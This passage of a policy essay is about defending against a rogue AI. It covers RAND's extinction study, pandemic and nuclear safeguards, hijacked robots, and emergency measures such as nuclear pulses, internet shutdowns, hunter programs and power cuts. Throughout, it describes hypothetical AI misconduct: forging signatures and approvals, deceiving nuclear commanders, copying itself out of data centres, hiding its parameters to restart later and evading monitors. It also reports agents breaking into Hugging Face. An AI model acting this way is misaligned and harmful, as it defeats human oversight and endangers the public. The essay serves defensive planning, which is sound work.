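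This doesn't automatically break the codes people use. Suppose an attacker turns the search for a 256-bit key into a puzzle with 10,000 switches. A method that took 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would need about 2^750, far more than the 2^256 needed to try every key. A method that took 2^√*n* steps would need only 2^100. Either method would refute the hypothesis, but only the second would find this key faster than trying every key. Both formulas are illustrations, not the running times of the new algorithms. A practical attack needs a method that is fast on puzzles of the size that real codes produce.

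The second piece of evidence is more direct but less public. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found cryptographic weaknesses. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026).

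Without the details, outsiders can't tell which codes are weaker. They can tell which safeguards rely on the kind of assumption now in doubt:

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Does it need a problem to be hard to compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and post-quantum encryption | Attackers can't find the key in time | Yes |
| Digital signatures on software updates | Attackers can't forge the signature in time | Yes |
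| Disconnected computer | There is no connection to use | No |
| Faraday cage | Metal blocks radio signals | No |
| Secret sharing | Too few parts reveal nothing about the key | No |
| Proof that a program has no memory errors | The program's logic | No |
| One-time pad | Every message remains possible | No |

Digital signatures matter as much as secrecy. Computers use them to check that a patch comes from the software's developer. An AI that could forge them could pass off its own code as a patch, and the organisations that installed updates fastest would be compromised first. Remote approvals often rely on signatures too, so the AI might forge the consent of all five approvers without talking to any of them.

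Defenders can replace weak encryption with a stronger kind, but installing it is as slow as installing any other patch. The new encryption also can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied. An AI that recorded a hospital's encrypted traffic in 2026 could read it later if it found a way to break the old encryption.

The one-time pad is unaffected because its proof of security doesn't depend on the attacker's speed. An AI that could solve every 3-SAT puzzle instantly could also try every possible key, but this would produce STOP, FIRE and every other four-letter message, and the results wouldn't show which one was sent. It would do better to steal the key, bribe the courier who carries it or read the message on Bob's screen.

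The pad is also hard to use in large networks. A hospital that exchanged 100 gigabytes a day with one laboratory would need 36.5 terabytes of random data a year, which fits on a few hard disks. But if 1,000 hospitals all wanted to communicate privately with one another, people would have to deliver and guard 499,500 separate sets of disks.

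## Pathogens, nuclear weapons and robots

Breaking into computers could give a rogue AI money and information, but it would have to act on the physical world to kill large numbers of people. The threats researchers discuss most are engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and hijacked robots. Some of these attacks might leave defenders only minutes to respond, while others would take years to prepare.

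### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether an AI could kill every human. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, who also co-wrote the work on Alice, Bob and AIvan, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They based this hypothesis on how numerous, adaptable and widely spread people are. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

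Nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions could not reach everybody, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. To leave only 4,000, the pathogen would have to kill 99.99995%. The team thought engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone they infected, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill the people in them separately. The team could not say whether extinction was likely in this scenario,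 but did not rule it out.

The third threat was deliberately heating the planet. Carbon dioxide alone would not wipe out humanity, because people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much more potent gases could leave nowhere habitable. The study called this "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though it was unclear how an AI would help cause it.

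Defenders would have more time against these gases than against any of the other threats. An AI that made 300 million tonnes over ten years would have to hide that it was making 30 million tonnes a year while scientists measured the gases in the air. But the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so governments would have to find and close the factories early.

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

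- the goal of killing everyone
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

An AI that lacked any one of these four abilities would fail in the attempt. Vermeer calls each scenario immensely challenging, but he also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. An AI could also combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic.

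Vermeer doesn't think this justifies halting AI development, because people value its benefits highly. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics, all of which would also protect against dangers that don't involve AI.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. On this view, an AI would first frighten or trick people into giving up control. If it wanted them dead, it could then take as long as it liked to kill them, and could order some people to build weapons to use against the rest.

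The bombing of Rotterdam shows that a country can surrender after losing very few of its people, but not that countries usually do. German bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941, a much larger share of the population, and Britain fought on. The Dutch also faced an army that had already overrun much of their country. An AI without an army would have to convince people in some other way that resistance was hopeless.

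Still, the reply exposes a limit of RAND's study. An AI that controls a living population can make people run its power stations, so it can work towards meeting RAND's fourth requirement after it has won. The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would keep to three methods that humans had already thought of.

RAND's findings are therefore reassuring about whether some people would survive an attack, but much less so about whether humans would stay in control. To stay in control, defenders have to keep hospitals, power stations and governments working, which is harder than keeping a few thousand people alive on remote islands.

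### How quickly vaccines arrive

Reactive defence against a disease means noticing it, identifying it and then making a vaccine or treatment. An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of Ebola virus, has been testing that process in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026.

Genetic sequencing showed that the outbreak began in February, about three months before the government declared it, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* explains that laboratories in the region also routinely used tests designed mainly for a different strain. The next dates come from WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* and Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy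 testing in DRC* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| February | The outbreak begins | About 90 days before |
| 5 May | The World Health Organization (WHO) hears of an unknown, deadly illness | 10 days before |
| 15 May | A laboratory confirms the virus | 0 |
| 24 July | The first volunteer receives a vaccine designed for it | 70 |
| 30 November | Researchers announce that this vaccine has entered a trial of whether it prevents the disease | 199 |

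By 30 November, the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, and there was still no approved vaccine.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a safe and effective vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the sequencing of the virus to emergency authorisation, according to Devex. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that two Bundibugyo vaccines were in early human trials 100 days after WHO declared an international emergency.

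Designing and making the vaccines took little of that time. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, and the Serum Institute of India produced Bundibugyo doses within two weeks of receiving the materials. If an AI had designed the COVID-19 vaccine instantly, the 326 days would have fallen to about 324.5.

Other steps were slower. Laboratories had survivors' blood samples but had to wait for agreements to move them across borders, and there was little capacity for animal tests. Researchers also have to follow vaccinated people long enough to see whether they fall ill. In Kelland, *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, CEPI's deputy head, Aurélia Nguyen, points out that more than 100 armed groups operate in the affected region. She thinks scientists can meet the 100-day goal only if they have done most of the work on related viruses before an outbreak starts.

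Ebola viruses spread mainly through contact with body fluids, and an airborne disease could spread much faster. *The Four Pillars*, an essay proposing defences against unknown pathogens, considers an airborne disease whose cases double every three days. After 33 doublings, or 99 days, one case would become 8.6 billion, more than the world's population. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of people to infect, but a vaccine that arrived 100 days after the first case would still be too late for most people.

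In practice, the 100 days would start later, when somebody identified the threat. The essay proposes recognising any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections doubled every three days, about 0.1% of people, or 8 million, would have caught it a month before that point. Even if vaccine makers then met their 100-day target, the vaccine would arrive about 70 days after most of the world had been infected.

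Routine sequencing could help meet that goal. Laboratories would read all the genetic material in a sample, rather than test for one known virus, and look for anything unfamiliar that was becoming more common. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on RAND exercises about a biological crisis, also proposes better surveillance and early warning. But earlier detection alone would not fill the 70-day gap, so something else has to slow the disease.

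### Slowing an outbreak without knowing its cause

Suppose each infected person infects three others, and each round of infection takes five days. If masks, clean air and staying at home together prevent a share *c* of infections, each person infects 3 × (1 − *c*) others instead. Starting with 1,000 infected people, the number of new cases in the tenth round, 50 days later, would be:

| Share of infections prevented | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round |
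|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59 million |
| 25% | 2.25 | 3.3 million |
| 50% | 1.5 | 58,000 |
| 67% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 6 |

Preventing half of the infections in every round of transmission reduces new infections in the tenth round by a factor of about 1,000, because the reductions multiply. If the growth rate stayed constant, an outbreak would also take about 85 days instead of 31 to grow from 0.1% of the population to nearly everyone. That is almost enough time to develop a vaccine in 100 days.

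An outbreak shrinks once each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. If *R* is the number each case would infect without protection, defenders have to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. This threshold is about 67% when *R* is 3 and 93% when *R* is 15, which is in the range for measles.

Several weak measures can together stop an outbreak. If three measures each prevent 40% of the infections that the others let through, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, remain. If each case would otherwise infect three people, it now infects about 0.65, and the outbreak dies out. Such measures work even when defenders don't know what the pathogen is, so they are more promising than vaccines for stopping one that a superintelligence might design.

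### Respirators and clean air

*The Four Pillars* starts from the fact that a pathogen has to enter the body to do harm. Air is the hardest route to block, because people can boil water and wash surfaces but can't stop breathing. The essay recommends elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. Many let through less than 1% of particles, giving a protection factor above 100. They cost less than $50, last more than ten years in storage, and work for six months without new filters.

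If an infected person and a healthy one both wear masks that block 99% of particles in each direction, only one particle in 10,000 (1% of 1%) gets through both. Some masks don't filter the air people breathe out, so a stockpile would have to consist of masks that do.

The essay cites estimates that between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep essential services running. Masks for 40 million of them would cost $2 billion at $50 each. The essay sets a more ambitious target of 30 million masks for less than $500 million, or less than about $17 each. Another of its goals is for workers to have their masks within 24 hours, so the masks would need to be near them before the outbreak.

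People also have to wear masks properly. A worker who took off a mask with a protection factor of 100 for 5% of the time spent in contaminated air would breathe in about 6% of the particles instead of 1%, which would reduce the effective protection factor to about 17. Workers therefore need safe places to eat and sleep, which would be hard to arrange if the pathogen survived in soil or dust. Putting masks on infected people wouldn't help in that case, since the danger would come from the surroundings.

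Filters can clean indoor air, as can far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), which kills bacteria and viruses. According to SecureBio's *Physical Defenses*, far-UVC lamps on walls and ceilings can clean the air without significant health risks to people in the room. They protect everyone there, including people who refuse to wear masks, but their light can't reach surfaces in shadow. GCSP's *Delay, Detect, Defend* classes such equipment as passive defence because it works without anyone first identifying the threat.

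These measures would also be harder for a rogue AI to sabotage than tests or vaccines. It could tamper with laboratory results or spread rumours that a vaccine was poisonous, but it couldn't disable a rubber mask remotely. It could still discourage people from wearing masks, and it could interfere with lamps and ventilation controlled over the internet, so a simple wall switch would be safer.

The main difficulty is that somebody has to buy and install all this in advance. Filters and lamps are easier to justify than a stockpile of masks because they could also reduce ordinary colds and flu. *The Four Pillars* estimates that early detection, masks and clean air could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. This is optimistic, especially for clean air, where several of the cheapest ideas still need testing. But even several times that amount would be far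 less than the estimated $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome.

### Seizing nuclear weapons or fooling their commanders

An AI could start a nuclear war by taking control of the weapons or by convincing the people who control them to fire. RAND considered both scenarios, and a third in which a government deliberately gives an AI a part in launch decisions. According to The Sociable, RAND also distinguished "soft" deception, such as false messages about what an enemy intends, from "hard" deception, such as fake radar data showing an attack.

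To seize nuclear weapons, an AI would have to get past safeguards built to prevent this, such as secret codes, isolated networks and crews who must act together. Defenders can strengthen these safeguards in peacetime by removing network connections and requiring more people to agree. They have years to do this and can test the result.

The same safeguards offer little protection against deception. They check that an order comes from the right person, so a president who has been fooled could still give a valid order. An AI would also need to fool only one nuclear-armed government into launching an attack, because the countries that government attacked might retaliate with real missiles.

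The defenders in this case are the people reading the warnings. A missile takes at most about 40 minutes to arrive, and in that time they must detect it, decide whether the warning is real and carry out any response. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. A capable AI could make a fake attack more convincing by simulating a larger number of missiles.

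Separate warning systems make deception harder, as long as they don't share software or communication lines. A phone call to the supposed attacker would also help, if neither side had reason to suspect that the other's voice was faked.

The best protection may be giving governments more time to decide whether to launch. A government whose submarines could retaliate after an attack can wait to see whether any warheads land, whereas one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground is under pressure to fire them while the enemy's are still in the air. Reducing that pressure takes years of military planning, but it would also reduce the danger from ordinary false alarms.

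RAND's conclusion that nuclear weapons can't cause extinction is not very reassuring. The Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that the full study still treated deception and unauthorised control of the weapons as serious risks.

### Robots that change sides

Unlike pathogens and missiles, which are dangerous whoever controls them, most robots are useful until somebody changes their instructions. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of machines, including cars, drones and household robots, might one day be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled enemy. If many of them shared a flaw, an attacker could take them over at once, and they would vastly outnumber the officials responsible for protecting the public.

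A software update can reach every robot of one model within hours, so defenders would have little time to react after noticing a problem. They need ways to stop a robot that don't depend on its software, such as a switch that physically disconnects the battery. Batteries also limit how long an attack can last. A small drone typically flies for about half an hour, and a hijacked fleet that nobody recharged would soon be harmless. Robots that could recharge and repair one another would be much more dangerous.

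Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, setting minimum security standards and favouring machines built for a single task. An attacker would have little use for a robot that can only clean floors, but could use one that walks, climbs and handles tools to do almost anything a person can. They also suggest banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. But the versatility that makes general-purpose robots dangerous also attracts buyers, and the researchers found that most, if not all, restrictions would risk making a country's industry less competitive.

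### What an AI still needs from people

Without robots, an AI depends on people to keep its computers running. According to RAND's study, the infrastructure AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people.

Different parts of that infrastructure would fail at different speeds. Electricity is the most urgent need, because someone has to supply fuel, balance the grid and repair damaged lines, and a data centre's backup generators usually hold enough fuel for only a few days. Cooling pumps and transformers might run for months or years before they needed replacing. Chips could last longer still. If 5% of an AI's remaining chips failed each year, half would still be working after about 13 years.

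An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would therefore probably run out of power long before it ran out of chips. It could prepare by securing solar panels, batteries and spare parts, but machines would still have to clean, repair and eventually replace them. To last indefinitely, it would also need mines, refineries, chip factories and the many specialised suppliers those factories rely on.

Nobody knows how large a workforce this would take. The estimate of 12 to 45 million essential American workers includes people who run hospitals and water supplies, which an AI wouldn't need. An AI that kept only a few data centres running might need far fewer workers.

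A rogue AI that needed a million capable robots and started with 1,000 would have to double their number ten times. This would take ten years if robots and their factories could double in number every year, or two and a half years if they could double every three months. Until then, the AI would need human labour, which might give it a reason for restraint.

Those years would protect people from extinction better than from losing control to the AI. In the meantime, it could recruit people through deception or threats, as Karnofsky suggested. According to RAND's study, spreading a pathogen would require either human help or generally capable robots. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks hiring or deceiving people would be easier than using robots.

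People and AI also depend on each other. A power company that replaced all its engineers with robots would become more dependent on the AI and make the AI less dependent on people. Keeping enough engineers to run the grid by hand would slow both changes, but the company would have to pay for skills it hardly used.

### Building the defences first

Respirators, clean air and secure robots fit a strategy called defensive acceleration, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023. Its supporters want to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. If people could block every weapon that a hostile AI or its users might try, they could tolerate widespread access to powerful AI without having to control everyone who had it.

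In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) also raise the "single domain" objection, that defences would have to work in every field where an attacker could do catastrophic harm. The defences would also have to be ready before the weapons. They doubt that this is possible, and give biological weapons as an example of something much easier to make than to stop. Threats cannot make up for missing defences either, since a terrorist who expects to die has little to fear from retaliation.

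The example is weaker than it looks because, although vaccines are slow, masks and filters work against many pathogens at once, including new ones. *The Four Pillars* predicts that detection will favour defenders in the long run, because recognising a dangerous organism should be easier than designing one. That seems plausible once somebody has collected a sample, but a pathogen can't be recognised in places where nobody is looking for it.

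The objection is stronger when the attacker is a superintelligence rather than a terrorist group. Terrorists may have the skills for only one kind of attack, so blocking it could stop them altogether, whereas a superintelligence could switch to another. Barnett and Scher themselves accept that defensive acceleration could avoid some risks, though not all.

They also suggest combining it with strict controls on the supply of materials for dangerous technologies. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check customers' orders with little inconvenience to legitimate researchers. If a company blocks a dangerous order, defenders don't need a vaccine against the pathogen it would have been used to make, but this works only if every supplier checks its orders.

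## Emergency measures once a rogue AI has spread

Masks, clean air and checks on DNA orders help only if they are in place before an attack. Once a rogue AI had copied itself onto machines in many countries, governments would have to target its hardware, its connections or the AI itself. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, has also examined whether they could. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he studied this because people kept proposing drastic remedies without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

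In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that officials had concluded it was about to cause a catastrophe. He considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He examined nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He set aside microwave weapons and strikes on power stations because they would be hard to carry out globally.

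### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse begins with a fast, intense burst that can destroy electronics, followed by a slower part that can wreck power grids. Vermeer focused on the fast burst because it could damage the computers running the AI.

The burst creates a voltage in any metal it passes through. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a wire one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which may be enough to destroy a small component attached to it. Longer wires pick up more. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the burst.

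A windowless building with metal walls reduces the burst's field to about a tenth of its strength outside, so the same wire inside would pick up only 50 volts. Brick and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have built-in protection against static shocks. Vermeer thinks the construction of large data centres may shield them especially well, which would make the AI's most valuable hardware some of the hardest to destroy. He thinks the only practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off.

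A strong pulse also covers a limited area. To produce the strongest field at ground level, the weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. Such an explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than 75% of the peak field strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. By the same arithmetic, covering all of it would take about 1,500. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long.

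The United States would need far fewer weapons if it knew which data centres the AI was using. But the United States could then cut off electricity to those data centres instead, which would do much less damage to everyone else.

To other nuclear powers, American warheads exploding above their territory and disabling their infrastructure would look like the start of a nuclear war. They might fire back unless the United States had convinced them beforehand that it was attacking an AI. The electromagnetic pulse could also do more harm to people than to the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, it might recover while its opponents had no electricity or telephones. Vermeer concluded that a nuclear pulse may not be a viable option.

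### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its existing copies from working together. The internet cannot be shut down from a single point, but Vermeer examined three systems it depends on.

One way to shut down the internet is to disrupt its routing. The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, which use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, withdrew these announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The United States would have to control almost all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A more secure version of BGP relies on certificates from a few central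 bodies, which a government could try to revoke instead, but few networks use this version.

The domain name system (DNS) is an easier target. It translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all American allies. But there are nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world, and many other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. The AI might not need DNS at all, because it could store the addresses of a million machines in about four megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph.

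The third target is the physical equipment. Networks connect their cables in more than 1,000 buildings called internet exchange points. Undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. Traffic is quite concentrated, and by one estimate 50 to 70% of the world's internet traffic in 2016 passed through a single county in Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite, private cable or connections within each country.

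| What governments would disable | Whose cooperation they would need | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Nearly all Tier 1 providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up its own routes through smaller networks |
| Domain names | 12 organisations, nine of them American | Use numerical addresses |
| Exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use private cables, satellites and local connections |

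Slower connections would still hinder the AI, but they would affect some activities more than others. If the AI were a one-terabyte file, it could send a copy of itself to another data centre in 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, this would take more than nine days. But a written instruction of 1,000 characters would arrive in under a second even at 10 kilobits per second. A partial shutdown might therefore greatly slow the AI's spread while barely affecting coordination among its existing copies.

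Shutting down the internet would harm people too, because banks, hospitals, traffic control and power companies all use it. People would also have to organise the hunt for the AI without it.

### Programs that hunt or starve the AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised programs that would spread through the internet the way the AI did. One type, "digital vermin", is based on an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and keep the processors busy with useless calculations. If the vermin took 90% of the computing power of an AI that was running a million copies of itself, the AI could run only 100,000. The vermin would also take the same share from any hospital or bank that used those machines.

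Digital vermin would have to break into computers and then change quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to delete them. Vermeer assumes that they could break in, because anyone facing such an AI would probably have access to similar hacking tools. He is less sure that they could survive. The vermin's designers might want a kill switch to remove them afterwards, but the AI might find the switch and use it first.

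A "hunter/killer AI" would instead find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It would have to be capable enough to win and stay under human control, and Vermeer warns that these two requirements may be incompatible. For example, people could approve each deletion to keep the hunter from destroying anything important. If the rogue were on 100,000 machines and each approval took a minute, 100 people would need almost 17 hours, during which the rogue could move to other machines.

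The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue would have to steal computing power from scattered machines and defend it. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, if an AI's abilities depend mainly on its computing power.

He thinks such tools are more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but still highly speculative, since nobody has shown that they could beat an adaptable opponent. A hunter also raises the broader question of whether people can trust general-purpose AIs to defend them.

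Vermeer suggests combining the measures, for example by releasing the hunters first, restricting the internet afterwards and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the measures can interfere with one another. A hunter can't reach a disconnected machine, and a nuclear pulse might destroy the data centres running the hunters. Vermeer concludes that even a combination might not be enough, and that the lack of good options makes prevention more important.

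### Finding every copy

Stopping an AI from acting is easier than getting rid of it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and threat neutralisation, which removes it. If a government reconnects its networks after containment alone, the AI can start again.

Suppose the AI has copies on 10,000 machines, and investigators have a 99.9% chance of finding each one. They would miss about 10 on average, and their chance of finding them all would be about 1 in 22,000. If the surviving copies doubled in number every day, there would be 10,000 again in about ten days. If slower networks slowed doubling to once a week, recovery would take about ten weeks, giving investigators time for several more searches.

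An AI could also prepare for its own defeat. Gruetzemacher describes one that splits its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, among many people's phones and home computers. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and, when governments seem to be relaxing their emergency measures, reassembles the parameters and restarts the AI. The restarted AI would run very slowly but would know what had gone wrong the first time.

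He thinks hunter programs would be more useful at this stage than in the first hours of a crisis, because they can't immediately cut the AI off from power or networks. The surest method would be to leave the old networks disconnected or replace the equipment. He doubts any government would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

### Cutting the power to a data centre

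Vermeer left out local measures because he was looking for ones that could work worldwide. But if the AI is still in one building, shutting down that building could solve the problem.

Gruetzemacher divides emergencies into three classes. In Class 0, responders need to disrupt at most one data centre. In Class 1, they have to restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down networks, groups of data centres or robots. Class 2 involves widespread emergency shutdowns of electricity or factories, which could endanger billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. He expects few emergencies to involve only two or three data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many.

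*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of cutting the power. It suggests that authorities would most want to do this when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify. An AI that had already spread across the world would survive a power cut at any one building.

Colgan and colleagues found that even in this favourable case, American officials could not quickly and legally cut the power. If the company refused to act, their most realistic option would be to ask a court to order a shutdown. Officials would first have to find out where the AI was running. Disconnecting the building from the grid might achieve nothing, because in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. An AI that noticed the disconnection could have days to respond unless someone also went in and stopped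 the generators. Colgan and colleagues also found that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and pay too little attention to how to do it.

The company running the AI can act much faster, at least while it still controls the machines. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff must now pause any activity that a monitoring system flags as dangerous, unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before that break-in.

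Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends partly on how quickly data can leave the building. The one-terabyte AI in the earlier example could send out two complete copies in that time at 10 gigabits per second. If the data centre limited its outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, a single copy would take about 22 hours. A cheap limit like this could therefore do more to stop the AI copying itself out than a faster decision would, provided the AI could not remove it.

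Emergency measures also can't begin until somebody notices a problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the monitors missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Testers designed these attacks specially, so the results don't show how often the monitors catch ordinary misbehaviour. But a rogue AI would also choose its methods with the monitors in mind.

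Local measures are therefore enough when responders know where every copy is and can stop them all before any leaves. Responders could well manage this against attacker (a), the single escaped system, in its first hours, but they are much less likely to manage it against a large population of copies that has had months to prepare.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Before a government can choose among these measures, it has to recognise that a rogue AI is attacking it. RAND explored this problem in four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 50 people played senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

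In the first half, a massive cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. The players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

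The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

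A government can't easily do all of these. Moving forces towards Taiwan would make it very hard to win China's help against an AI, and treating a Chinese attack as an AI accident could leave Taiwan exposed.

Learning that AI agents carried out the attack would not show whether a rogue AI or a hostile state was behind it, because a state would probably use AI as well. Suppose officials initially see a 10% chance of a rogue AI and a 90% chance of a hostile state. They assume a rogue AI would always use AI agents and a state would use them 80% of the time. Discovering that AI agents carried out the attack would then raise the chance of a rogue AI only to about 12%.

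Officials would learn more by finding out who else had been harmed. Suppose the suspected state has suffered equally serious damage. If they would expect to see that in 90% of attacks by a rogue AI but only 5% of attacks by that state, the chance of a rogue AI rises from 12% to about 71%. To use this evidence, they would have to believe what a rival government told them about its own losses. That is a good reason to set up a private channel between the two governments before a crisis, which the players also asked for.

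A capable AI could make attribution harder by planting evidence against a government. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that AI may make it impossible to say confidently who launched some attacks. They are particularly concerned about sophisticated cyberattacks, biological weapons with delayed effects, and disinformation that hides the culprit.

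The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down the right machines. They didn't know which were most vulnerable, and many belonged to private companies or came from abroad. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines.

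After learning that they faced a rogue AI, the players in every exercise wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted:

- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, probably with help from AI companies
- communications that the AI had not compromised
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
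- ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the crisis
- a detailed response plan, which they thought the United States had not prepared.

They also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people might destroy machines the government needed to end the crisis.

The exercises are better evidence about confusion within a government than about whether investigators could identify a rogue AI, because the organisers told the players the answer in the second half. The organisers also chose a scenario in which the AI had already spread very widely, and many players thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible.

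### Preparing for the emergency

Governments could reduce many of these difficulties by preparing in advance. Vermeer ruled out measures that needed long negotiations because he assumed a sudden crisis. If countries had already agreed on what to do, each could shut down its own networks and data centres, and the United States would not have to disable them from abroad.

An emergency response would first require agreement on what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception, and recommends agreeing on the response before an AI reaches a critical threshold.

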